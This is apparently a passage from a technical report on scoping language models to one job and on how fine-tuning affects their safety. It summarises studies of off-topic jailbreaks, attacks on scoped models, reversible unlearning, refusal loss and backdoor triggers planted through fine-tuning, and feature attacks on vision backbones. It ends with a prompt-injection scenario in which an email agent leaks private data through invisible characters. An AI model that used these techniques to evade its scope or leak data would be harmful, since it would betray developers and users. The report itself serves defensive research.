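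Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) argue in *OffTopicEval* that even a harmless off-topic answer is a warning, because a model that ignores one of its developer's rules may ignore others. This is plausible, but models don't treat all rules alike. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 resisted nearly all the injected office tasks but often followed injections that were less harmful. An assistant that writes an off-topic poem might still refuse to reveal a customer's address.

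### How often models stay on topic

Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a scheduler of medical appointments. Each prompt sets out what the assistant may and may not do, gives examples of refusals and includes rules for resisting attempts to change its instructions. Each assistant received 50 legitimate questions and 3,351 plainly off-topic ones from a collection of factual exam questions. A Llama model also rewrote every off-topic question to look like part of the assistant's job. These are some of the results in English:

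| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plainly off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
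| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The 12 open models in the main comparison refused an average of 70% of plainly off-topic questions and 26% of disguised ones. The best commercial models did far better, but GPT-5 still answered more than a third of the disguised questions.

Lei and colleagues combine the results into one score. If A is the share of legitimate questions accepted and R is the average of the two refusal rates, the score is

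2AR / (A + R)

Mistral has the highest score of the open models in the main comparison, 80%, and the large Qwen3 model scores 78%. But Mistral turns away more than a quarter of legitimate customers, while Qwen3 answers most disguised questions, so a shop choosing between them would need to look at both rates.

Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. Across seven sizes of Qwen3, it lowered the average refusal rate for plainly off-topic questions from 70% to 50%. Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model find a justification for answering, especially when a question is disguised. But in their results, the average refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 17% to 23%, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Most of the rise came from two models, one of which went from 24% to 93%.

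Lei and colleagues also found that models refused disguised questions less often after answering one earlier in the same conversation. When the models acted as a human-resources helper, Llama 3.3's refusal rate fell from 69% to 3%, and Mistral's from 93% to 29%.

Lei and colleagues tailored their "adaptive" disguised questions only to each assistant's job. The Llama model wrote them without seeing the assistant's replies, so a persistent user might do better. With further rewriting, Lei and colleagues got both ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question outside their assigned jobs.

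The newest models in the study are from 2025, and nobody appears to have published results on this benchmark for 2026 models. The closest recent evidence is OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra, which resisted nearly every attempt by users to override its instructions. But a disguised question isn't an open attempt to override instructions, so a model could do well on that test and still go off topic.

### Repairing the prompt

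A user's message comes after the system prompt, and Lei and colleagues suspected that it weakens the prompt's influence. They tried adding one of two instructions after each message. The first tells the model to reduce the question to its simplest form before responding, which should remove the disguise. The second tells the model to forget the text above and concentrate on the system prompt. These are the results for five models:

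| Model | Legitimate accepted: no repair | Legitimate accepted: simplify | Legitimate accepted: reminder | Disguised refused: no repair | Disguised refused: simplify | Disguised refused: reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 99.6% | 91.4% | 98.3% | 4.2% | 37.1% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 84.6% | 88.6% | 86.2% | 24.0% | 73.3% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.7% | 92.7% | 37.1% | 18.2% | 19.5% | 69.3% |
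| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 63.4% | 74.5% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 81.9% | 56.6% | 37.3% | 70.6% | 93.8% |

The reminder is only one sentence long, but it worked well for Llama and Qwen3. It made Gemma and Flash-Lite refuse about half or more of all legitimate questions. It also worked well for Mistral in English, but in Hindi the model's acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 67% to 19%. A developer therefore has to test such a fix on the exact model and language it will serve. Lei and colleagues didn't test disguises written to defeat the added instructions.

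### Training a model to refuse

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared prompting with several kinds of training. The models are now old, but the study remains useful because it tested the methods side by side. The main ones were:

- **System prompt.** The prompt names the permitted tasks and tells the model to answer everything else with "I cannot answer that." The other methods also use this prompt.
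- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model trains on correct answers to legitimate requests and on that same refusal for off-topic ones.
- **Preference training.** The model learns to prefer the correct answer over the refusal for legitimate requests, and the reverse for off-topic ones. The formula is the one SecAlign uses.
- **Probe.** A small separate network reads the model's internal activations and decides whether to accept the request. The model itself doesn't change.
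- **Circuit breakers.** Training changes the model's internal representations of off-topic requests so much that it can't continue normally.

Circuit breakers need two formulas. Let h be the original model's representation of a request and h′ the representation in the model during training. For legitimate requests, training reduces

‖h − h′‖²

which keeps the representation where it was. For off-topic requests, it reduces

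max(0, cos(h, h′))

This reaches zero once the new representation is at right angles to the old one. The model then often repeats one token over and over. Yunis and colleagues counted this output as a rejection, though a customer would see gibberish.

In their test of models with several permitted tasks, one version of Mistral 7B could do six kinds of classification and writing, and another could do maths and run simple programs. Each trained to refuse the other's tasks. Yunis and colleagues then added two kinds of request that neither had seen in training: exam-style questions and a mix of general requests, such as for recipes. The rejection rates were:

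| Method | Classification and writing: legitimate | Classification and writing: familiar off-topic | Classification and writing: unfamiliar off-topic | Maths and programs: legitimate | Maths and programs: unfamiliar off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
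| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

Almost every trained version rejected nearly all off-topic requests of the kinds it was trained on. Unfamiliar requests are a better test, because a shop can't collect examples of everything customers might ask. The probe and circuit breakers did best on these, but the probe also rejected 19% of legitimate requests in the first setting. Circuit breakers rejected as many legitimate requests as the system prompt alone, because their training preserves the original model's behaviour on those requests, including its mistakes.

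Supervised fine-tuning gave the best answers to legitimate requests but rejected only 28% of unfamiliar ones in the first setting, fewer than the system prompt alone did. That model's training included refusals only for maths and programs, so it could have learned to refuse only requests that looked like calculations and still answer one for a recipe. It was also trained to answer six other kinds of request, which may have made it more likely to answer new ones. The maths model was trained on refusals for six kinds of task and rejected 52% of the same unfamiliar requests.

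Other experiments support this explanation. When Yunis and colleagues spread the same number of refused examples over more kinds of task, fine-tuning became much better at rejecting unfamiliar requests. With enough variety, the simplest rule that fits the examples is to refuse everything except the permitted job. Circuit breakers did better than fine-tuning when variety was low, but small changes in the length of training sharply changed their results. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning and a probe unless varied examples are hard to get.

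Researchers have also been able to scope a model quite finely, for example to summaries of news but not of other texts. *Steering to Say No* (2026) extends configurable scoping to models that accept images. Its method adjusts the model's activations while the model runs. It strikes a better balance between failing to refuse off-topic questions and wrongly refusing on-topic ones than the methods it was compared with.

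### Scoped models under attack

Yunis and colleagues also attacked their scoped Mistral models. The attacker could edit only the user's message or conversation, not the system prompt. The attacks included a false system prompt that permitted the forbidden task, a legitimate exchange before the off-topic request, and TAP, the automated method that later worked very well on Gemini.

The system prompt and supervised fine-tuning resisted attacks poorly, and preference training failed often. Circuit breakers, with or without fine-tuning first, best balanced resisting attacks with accepting legitimate requests. The probe was also strong, but it rejected too many legitimate requests, and a legitimate exchange beforehand weakened it in one setting. None of the methods came close to stopping every attack. The results for the TAP attack are less certain than the rest because it was so resource-intensive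 that Yunis and colleagues tried only ten prompts from each category.

Requests encoded in Base64 got past every method, but the replies were mostly generic greetings or invalid Base64, which are of no use to an attacker.

The models' internal representations may explain why circuit breakers held up better. Fine-tuning and preference training mainly changed the representations of the last few tokens before the response, while circuit breakers changed them throughout the request. An attacker may find it easier to undo a change concentrated in one place. This evidence is only correlational, because Yunis and colleagues didn't alter the representations to test the explanation.

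### A limit that no prompt can raise

Emde and colleagues wanted a mathematical guarantee, and got one by using a specialised model to check a general-purpose one. The specialised model, called the guide, is small and has learned only from text about the job. The general-purpose model L writes a response y to a prompt x. The guide G then calculates the probability of y without seeing x. The system releases the response only if

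log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN

where N is the number of tokens in the response and k is a threshold the developer chooses. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

A released response can't be more than 2^(kN) times as probable under L as under G, and the system has at most T chances to produce it. For every prompt x, the probability that the system outputs y is therefore at most

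2^(kN) × T × G(y)

This limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so no wording can raise it. Suppose L gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.1. The guide might give each token 0.05 if the answer is about the job and 0.01 if it isn't. With k = 2, the system allows L's probability per token to be up to four times the guide's, so it releases the on-topic answer and blocks the off-topic one. To get the off-topic answer released, an attacker would need a prompt that makes L very unlikely to write it. With T = 1, the probability that the system gives that answer is at most 4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about one in a hundred trillion.

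The guarantee makes the model less accurate. Emde and colleagues tested a medical assistant that combined Llama 3 8B with a guide of 184 million parameters. Without restrictions, Llama scored 73.4% on a set of medical questions. When they capped the probability of each off-topic response in their test set at one in 100,000, the score fell to 66.7%. A cap of one in ten billion lowered it to 47.7%. Using the guide alone would lower the score even further, because it is much worse than Llama at answering questions.

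The guarantee also limits only the probability of each particular response, not the overall probability of an off-topic response. Someone who wants free code will accept any of a vast number of working programs. The limit for all of them together is the sum of their separate limits, which nobody can calculate in practice.

The system also makes mistakes because the guide doesn't receive the prompt. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax assistant whose guide's training data often included the answer "Once a year." The system might release the same answer to a customer who asks how often to shower.

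### Refusing and being unable

An assistant confined to one job may refuse to write code, but it still has the ability, so any prompt that gets past the refusal gives the attacker full use of it. A spam classifier has no such ability to expose. A developer might hope to protect a language model in the same way through unlearning, which is further training to remove chosen knowledge or skills while preserving the rest.

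*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) reports unlearning methods that cut a model's performance on a chosen skill by more than 80% on ordinary tests, while its performance on other skills and general knowledge fell by less than 10%. But a low score on these tests shows only that the model no longer uses the skill when someone asks normally.

Several studies have found that models often retain knowledge after unlearning. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered supposedly forgotten facts by changing only the prompt. According to the paper, unlearning draws the model's attention away from certain key words, so emphasising those words can bring the facts back. This is the most worrying result for a model used as a shop assistant, because any customer can change a prompt.

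Further training can also restore what a model seems to have lost. When *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained models on the forgotten material, those treated with older unlearning methods recovered it rapidly. Models treated with the paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as a model trained from the start without the material. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), even harmless training data that doesn't contain the forgotten material can bring it back.

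*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that retraining can restore unlearned knowledge because unlearning mostly changes the few directions in which a model's representations vary most, and changes in those directions are easy to reverse. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing unlearning methods generally suppress the output but leave the knowledge in the model's internal representations. The evidence so far mostly supports this, although results from newer methods show that some changes are harder to reverse than others.

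How much this matters depends on the attacker's access. A shop's customers can't retrain its model, so they have to find a prompt that works, but anyone who can download the weights can try either method. Unlearning is also better suited to removing a short list of forbidden topics than to confining a model to one job, which would mean removing a nearly endless list of other topics.

### Keeping only what the job needs

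Pruning keeps the parts of a model needed for the job and deletes the rest. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) measured how much removing each neuron changed a model's error on the chosen job. They then deleted the neurons whose removal changed the error least and trained the remaining network on the job to recover lost performance.

Michaud and colleagues first tried pruning on small networks that had learned to solve two unrelated puzzles. The networks often used the same neurons for both. Even when the researchers pruned a network as far as they could without losing its ability to solve the first puzzle, a little retraining often restored part of its ability to solve the second. The outcome varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

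Extra training before pruning gave a better result. Michaud and colleagues trained the network on the first puzzle while adding a penalty for each neuron,

λ Σ √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

where the sum runs over all neurons and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This pushes all the weights of an unneeded neuron towards zero together. In the network they examined afterwards, they could no longer recover the second puzzle, however much or little they pruned. This is the best evidence here that narrowing can remove an ability, but it comes from a tiny network with artificial tasks.

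The results for a real language model are less encouraging. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama 3.2 1B to specialise in Python code. After retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. Their method evidently couldn't find a separate group of Python neurons. They also didn't test whether the pruned model could still do other tasks.

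Training a narrow model from the start avoids having to remove abilities later, but it may make the job harder to learn. In another experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a difficult puzzle together with the four simpler puzzles it was made from, and 27 learned the difficult one. When they trained 40 networks on the difficult puzzle alone, none learned it. They warn that the puzzle was contrived and that many real jobs, such as driving, don't need such broad training.

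Whether anyone can build a narrow model as good as a general one may depend on how general models work. If a model's abilities come from many separate mechanisms, a developer could in principle keep the ones a shop assistant needs and delete the rest. If they come from one shared mechanism, which Michaud and colleagues consider possible, deleting the ability to write code could also damage the ability to understand customers.

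## Does fine-tuning bring weaknesses of its own?

Developers usually build a narrow language model by fine-tuning a general-purpose one, and rarely by pruning or training from scratch. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights in ways they may not intend. The new model may refuse fewer harmful requests or be easier to fool than the original. It may also keep the original's weaknesses, which attackers can often study because the original is public.

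### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models of the time on public collections of ordinary requests and answers. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. These are the shares of responses that got the worst rating:

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
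|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaVA-Instruct (about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ten other examples, which contained nothing harmful but taught the model to obey every instruction, raised the rate from 0% to 87.3%.

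Both models are now obsolete. The Alpaca and Dolly datasets also cover many kinds of request, so training on them makes a model more willing to help in general. These results don't show what would happen to a model trained only for a narrower task, such as summarising a shop's reviews.

### How general is the effect?

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small Llama and Mistral models on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets and tested 150 saved versions. In every case, the fine-tuned models carried out substantially more of 440 unsafe requests than the originals. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training examples. With different seeds, Llama models trained for equally long on the same data carried out between 73% and 82% of the requests.

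Fraser and colleagues describe both original models as instruction-tuned, but they give the names of the base versions. If they used base models, part of the increase may have come from the models learning to answer requests at all. Hewitt and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can easily teach this.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by starting from instruction-tuned models. Training on just 100 Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. But the training was aggressive enough to lower Llama's score on a general-knowledge exam from 68.6% to 55.0%. A careful developer would probably have noticed the damage and trained more gently.

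The fine-tuned models that people publish look much better. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested public models derived from two small originals and found "not a uniform safety collapse". Eight models related to Llama 3.2 1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than its instruction-tuned version, with results ranging from 17.5 points lower to 6.2 points higher. Four models derived from Qwen3 1.7B averaged 0.7 points higher than the original.

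The Llama average includes the base version, which had no safety training to lose. Without the base version, the average drop is 3.1 points. Han and Takahashi also deliberately included some unsafe models, such as one whose maker had removed its refusals, but they favoured well-documented models, which may be safer than most.

A higher safety score isn't always an improvement. Fine-tuning one Qwen model to call software tools raised its safety score by 18.5 points, but its refusal rate on harmless requests also rose by 29.7 points.

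### Why so little training can do so much

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations that researchers have proposed. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a response, or depend on a small share of the model's weights. Either would make it easy to disturb. The fine-tuning data may also resemble the data used in safety training and override what the model learned from it. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, also treat similarity between datasets as a factor in their mathematical analysis.

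How much the training data differs from the model's own output seems to matter too. When Fraser and colleagues trained a Llama model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, it became only slightly less safe. Training it on the same questions with the datasets' original answers reduced its safety much more. The training procedure was the same, so the content or format of the answers must have caused most of the difference.

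Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. To test this, they estimated at each layer which word the model was leaning towards as the start of its response. They calculated a margin,

m = (highest score of any refusal word) − (highest score of any compliance word)

so a positive m means that the model leans towards refusing. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and further, so m never became positive.

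They then copied the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. If m₀ is the final margin in the fine-tuned model, m₁ the margin in the original and m′ the margin after copying, the share of the difference that copying restores is

(m′ − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

Copying the last layer restored 96.9%. This was almost inevitable, because the model calculates its next word directly from the last layer's output, so copying that layer replaces nearly everything that determines the word. The result is therefore weak evidence for Guo and colleagues' view that the last layer causes the change.

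The ease of repair is better evidence that fine-tuned models can still recognize harmful requests, since a model that had forgotten which requests are harmful should be harder to repair. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten examples of refusals brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Forcing the response to begin with an apology, with no further training, cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. However, both repairs could also make a model refuse harmless requests, and the knowledge tests used to check for side effects wouldn't detect this.

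### Precautions

The method of fine-tuning makes a large difference. Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA. These are the shares of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer:

| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
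| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |

LoRA protected both models when there was little fine-tuning data, but Llama lost much of that protection with 5,000 examples. Extra safety training beforehand didn't help reliably. A Llama model trained on 256 additional safety examples gave no unsafe answers at first, but after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, 85.7% of its answers were unsafe, a higher rate than the ordinary version's.

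Choosing the harmless examples carefully helped somewhat, but the rate stayed too high for a product. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to find the examples that should interfere least with safety. With random examples, the ordinary Llama model's rate was 76.2%. One method reduced it to 52.7% and the other to 66.7%.

A developer can also mix refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of very harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples, the rate was 22.1%, so the extra examples didn't lower it further.

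The format of safety examples mixed into fine-tuning data may matter more than their number. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rewrite safety examples in the style of the task data. A model trained on multiple-choice questions, for example, would also be trained on refusals in that style. With this method, harmful requests succeeded less than 1% of the time even when the training data was deliberately malicious, compared with 5% to 84% for other ways of mixing in safety data.

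Fine-tuning can make a model slightly safer on most requests but much less safe on a few, which an average safety score could miss. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) therefore changes the training objective to limit how often safety gets worse, and reports fewer such cases than with standard methods.

Han and Takahashi designed a repair for developers who download a model that someone else has fine-tuned. They compare the original model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction v, a list of numbers with length 1, that separates the two. They then change some of the fine-tuned model's weight matrices W by adding

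ΔW = λ v(vᵀW)

The repair strengthens the part of each matrix's output that lies along the direction v and leaves the rest unchanged. With λ = 0.2, that part grows by 20%, which should make harmful requests easier for later layers to distinguish. The same direction works for many models derived from one original, so the repair needs no further training.

The repair raised the Llama group's average safety score by about 8.5 points, with little change in general ability or wrongful refusals. Safety also improved in the Qwen group, but these other measures worsened more than in the Llama group. Han and Takahashi tested only fixed prompts, so the repair might not withstand jailbreaks designed to defeat it.

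### Learning more than the lesson

The models above mostly became more willing to carry out users' harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is a broader change, in which training on one narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. According to Fraser and colleagues, the term comes from an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. The model then gave misaligned responses to a range of queries unrelated to code.

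This experiment differs from ordinary specialisation because its training data contains examples of bad behaviour. A summariser trained on honest summaries doesn't see such examples, although it may still refuse fewer harmful requests than before. The risk is more realistic for a developer who trains a coding assistant on a large collection of programs without checking them for security flaws. But the experiment deliberately taught the model to write insecure code, so it doesn't show that a few accidental flaws would have the same effect.

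A developer could also miss the change by testing only whether the model refuses harmful requests. A model might pass that test and still give malicious advice in response to an innocent question.

### Planted examples

An attacker who can add to the training data can teach a model bad behaviour. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues in which even a small percentage of harmful examples in an otherwise harmless dataset made a model less safe.

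Qi and colleagues showed that such an attack can escape an ordinary safety test. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that contained a secret phrase and 100 examples of refusing harmful requests that lacked it. The resulting model gave very harmful responses to 4.2% of harmful requests without the phrase, not far above the original model's 1.8%, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have thought it was reasonably safe. When they added the phrase to the same requests, the rate rose to 63.3%.

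A fine-tuned model may inherit the effects of text that attackers planted in its pretraining data, and its fine-tuning data gives them a second opportunity to plant text. The online shop, for example, might train its summariser on real reviews, some of which a competitor could have written. A hostile review could hijack Jatmo's teacher model, and the specialised model would then train on the attacker's output.

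A fine-tuning dataset is at least small enough to inspect. Jatmo needs only a few hundred examples, which one person could read in a day. Automatic checks are less dependable. In Qi and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 openly harmful instructions. GPT-4 flagged all 100 but missed other examples that taught obedience without mentioning anything harmful.

### Classifiers that become easier to fool

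Fine-tuning can also make a model more vulnerable to adversarial examples, as it did for the medical models that Pramana and colleagues tested. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) looks for the same effect in text classifiers on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of these classifiers were made by fine-tuning another classifier, forming chains in which the original model is called "upstream" and the fine-tuned one "downstream".

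Qin and colleagues chose ten upstream-downstream pairs and attacked both models in each pair with six methods, including TextFooler. In eight pairs, the downstream model was easier to fool, with an attack success rate 16.84 percentage points higher on average. All eight used the BERT architecture. The other two pairs used ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, and their downstream models were harder to fool. (The paper's abstract gives an average increase of 12.60%, without explaining the difference.)

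The improvement in the ELECTRA pairs may come from ELECTRA's pretraining, which teaches it to spot words that another model has replaced. Many text attacks work by replacing words. This explanation is plausible, but two pairs are too few to confirm it.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that all the attacks started from English reviews of films and products, even though many of the models were trained for other tasks, and some for other languages. In one of the two pairs with the largest drops in robustness, the upstream model detected hate speech in English tweets and the downstream one detected harassment in Spanish. The attack success rate was more than 30 points higher on the downstream model, but a Spanish harassment detector isn't meant for English film reviews. The increase may be due more to the change of language than to fine-tuning. A fairer test would attack each model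 with texts from its own task.

These experiments also started from models that were already classifiers, so they show what can happen when a developer fine-tunes a specialised model again. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a developer first specialises a general-purpose model.

### Attacking what many models share

A few models are the starting point for many others. In Qin and colleagues' data, the ten most popular upstream classifiers accounted for 31% of upstream-downstream pairs, and one of them had 137 known descendants. If the descendants keep the original's weaknesses, an attacker who studies one public model can prepare attacks on all of them. Attackers gain a similar advantage when they use general-purpose models for tabular data as substitutes for private models.

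Sharing is even more direct with images. Many specialised image models put a small output network g on top of a public backbone f, which turns an image x into features f(x).

An ordinary attack on the task looks for a change to x that makes g(f(x)) wrong, so the attacker has to know g or have a good substitute for it. An attack on the features needs only f. It looks for a small change δ that minimises

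cos(f(x + δ) − μ, f(x) − μ)

where μ is the average of the features over many images. This makes the altered image's features as different as possible from the original's, so any output network that relies on them is likely to fail.

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, compared the two kinds of attack on a small version of DINOv2, a public backbone from Meta. One output network classified images and another outlined the objects in them, which researchers call segmentation:

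| Target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| The classification answer | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| The segmentation answer | 40.6% | 9.2% |
| The backbone's features | 0.1% | 11.6% |

The attack on the features damaged each task nearly as much as an attack designed for that task. The attack on the classification output also badly damaged segmentation, so an attack on one task can harm another even when it doesn't target the features.

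Using a general-purpose model zero-shot, meaning without further training, does not avoid this weakness, because the model also relies on its backbone. A feature attack reduced CLIP's zero-shot accuracy from 56.0% to 0.03%. It also harmed PaliGemma, a model that answers written questions about images, even though the attacker ignored its language model. PaliGemma's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 41.6% on questions that needed more than a number or a yes or no.

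### Does full fine-tuning break the link?

Pulfer and colleagues also made attacks on three public backbones and tried them on specialised classifiers built from those backbones. Some classifiers added only a small output layer to an unchanged backbone, some used LoRA, and some used full fine-tuning. The table gives their accuracy under the feature attack:

| Backbone | Output layer only | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
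|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

Full fine-tuning clearly broke the link here, while LoRA barely helped. Attacks on the original classifiers' answers gave similar results, with accuracy at 76% to 92% after full fine-tuning and about 5% to 6% after LoRA.

The attacks no longer fit the fully fine-tuned models, but an attacker with access to the new weights could make ones that did, so these figures don't show that the models were robust. A company that wants this protection has to keep its fine-tuned weights private, and even then an attacker may be able to learn enough by querying the model.

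In text, weaknesses seem to survive fine-tuning more often. Qin and colleagues took texts that had led to successful attacks on an upstream classifier and used them to attack its downstream version. These attacks succeeded 78.57% of the time, compared with 58.24% for texts in general. Knowing which texts worked upstream therefore raised the success rate by only about 20 percentage points, because most of those attacks would have worked anyway.

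A developer may have to choose between these protections. LoRA changes the original model less, which is probably why it preserved refusals better in Guo and colleagues' tests. For the same reason, it leaves the backbone's weaknesses in place. But the evidence for the two effects comes from different kinds of model, and none of these studies measured both on the same one.

### One pattern, seven models

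Attacks can even carry over between backbones that different organisations trained separately. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied seven public backbones for microscope images of tissue. All seven are general-purpose within pathology, and developers build classifiers on them for tasks such as detecting cancer.

The researchers used one backbone, UNI2-h, to create a single faint noise pattern that they could add to any image. They then tested it on new images with seven unchanged backbones, each with a small classifier on top. The classifiers had to choose among nine types of tissue, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 12.3% with UNI2-h itself, from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath. It also fell with the other four. Random noise of the same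 strength had almost no effect, so the damage came from the pattern's design.

The pattern also lowered accuracy by about 20 points on a separate collection of tumour images. Noise tailored to individual images made every prediction on those images wrong but left accuracy on other images at 95.0%. An attack aimed at general features is therefore less powerful on each image but works on almost any image.

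Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks transferred much less between different backbones for everyday photographs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pathology models have all learned to represent tissue in similar ways. They also used stronger noise, with a limit of 20/255 per pixel compared with Pulfer and colleagues' 8/255, which may explain part of the difference. Since Wang and colleagues never fine-tuned the backbones, their results don't show whether full fine-tuning would have protected a hospital's classifier.

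### When the output is only a label

Losing refusals matters most for a model that can write anything. If the shop fine-tunes a chat model to answer customers, any customer could ask it for something harmful, and the shop may not know the model has become more likely to comply. A BERT spam filter only labels messages, so it has no refusals to lose, and fine-tuning it on spam won't enable it to write malware.

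Reduced robustness and inherited weaknesses are more serious for the spam filter, because its attacker wants a wrong label. Poisoning threatens both models. A planted example could teach the filter to pass messages that contain a certain phrase, or the chat model to drop its safeguards when a prompt contains such a phrase.

A language model fine-tuned to give short, fixed answers falls between a general-purpose model and one trained for a single task. Eiras and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on seven such tasks, including true-or-false questions, multiple-choice questions and maths problems. They found that a well-meaning developer was unlikely to make the model more harmful. A malicious developer could still do so by rewriting the same data as instructions to an obedient assistant, and the altered data passed automatic filters.

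The finding about well-meaning developers has at least one exception. According to Fraser and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues (2024) found that the chat version of Llama 2 7B had weaker safeguards after training on GSM8K, a set of maths problems that Eiras and colleagues also used. So the details of training evidently matter even for a narrow task.

The risks of fine-tuning are therefore easier to contain for a developer who needs only a label. The worst result is a wrong label, and the developer can measure how often that happens by attacking the finished model with examples from its task. A model with open-ended output needs both those tests and new safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, preferably on several training runs, because one run may produce a much safer model than another.

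## Does limiting what the system can do work better than narrowing the model?

Scoping, fine-tuning and training against injections are all meant to make attacks succeed less often. A developer can also assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the harm they can do. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access it needs for its job. For a general-purpose model, the developer restricts the model's data, tools and outputs without changing its abilities.

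### One assistant, three sets of permissions

If an assistant uses a general-purpose model to handle email, an attacker can reach the model by sending the user a message with hidden instructions. This example assumes the model always obeys them.

In the first version of the assistant, the model reads one message at a time and may return only a label, such as "urgent" or "invoice". Ordinary software discards any output that isn't on a fixed list of labels. An attacker can make the model mislabel the hostile message but can't affect any other message. A specialised classifier that made the same mistake would do the same harm.

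In the second version, the model drafts replies and the user decides whether to send them. The attacker can now put a false statement or a dangerous link in a draft. If the model also searches the mailbox for background, the draft could contain private information. The user might not notice it, because the model could encode it in invisible characters, as Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

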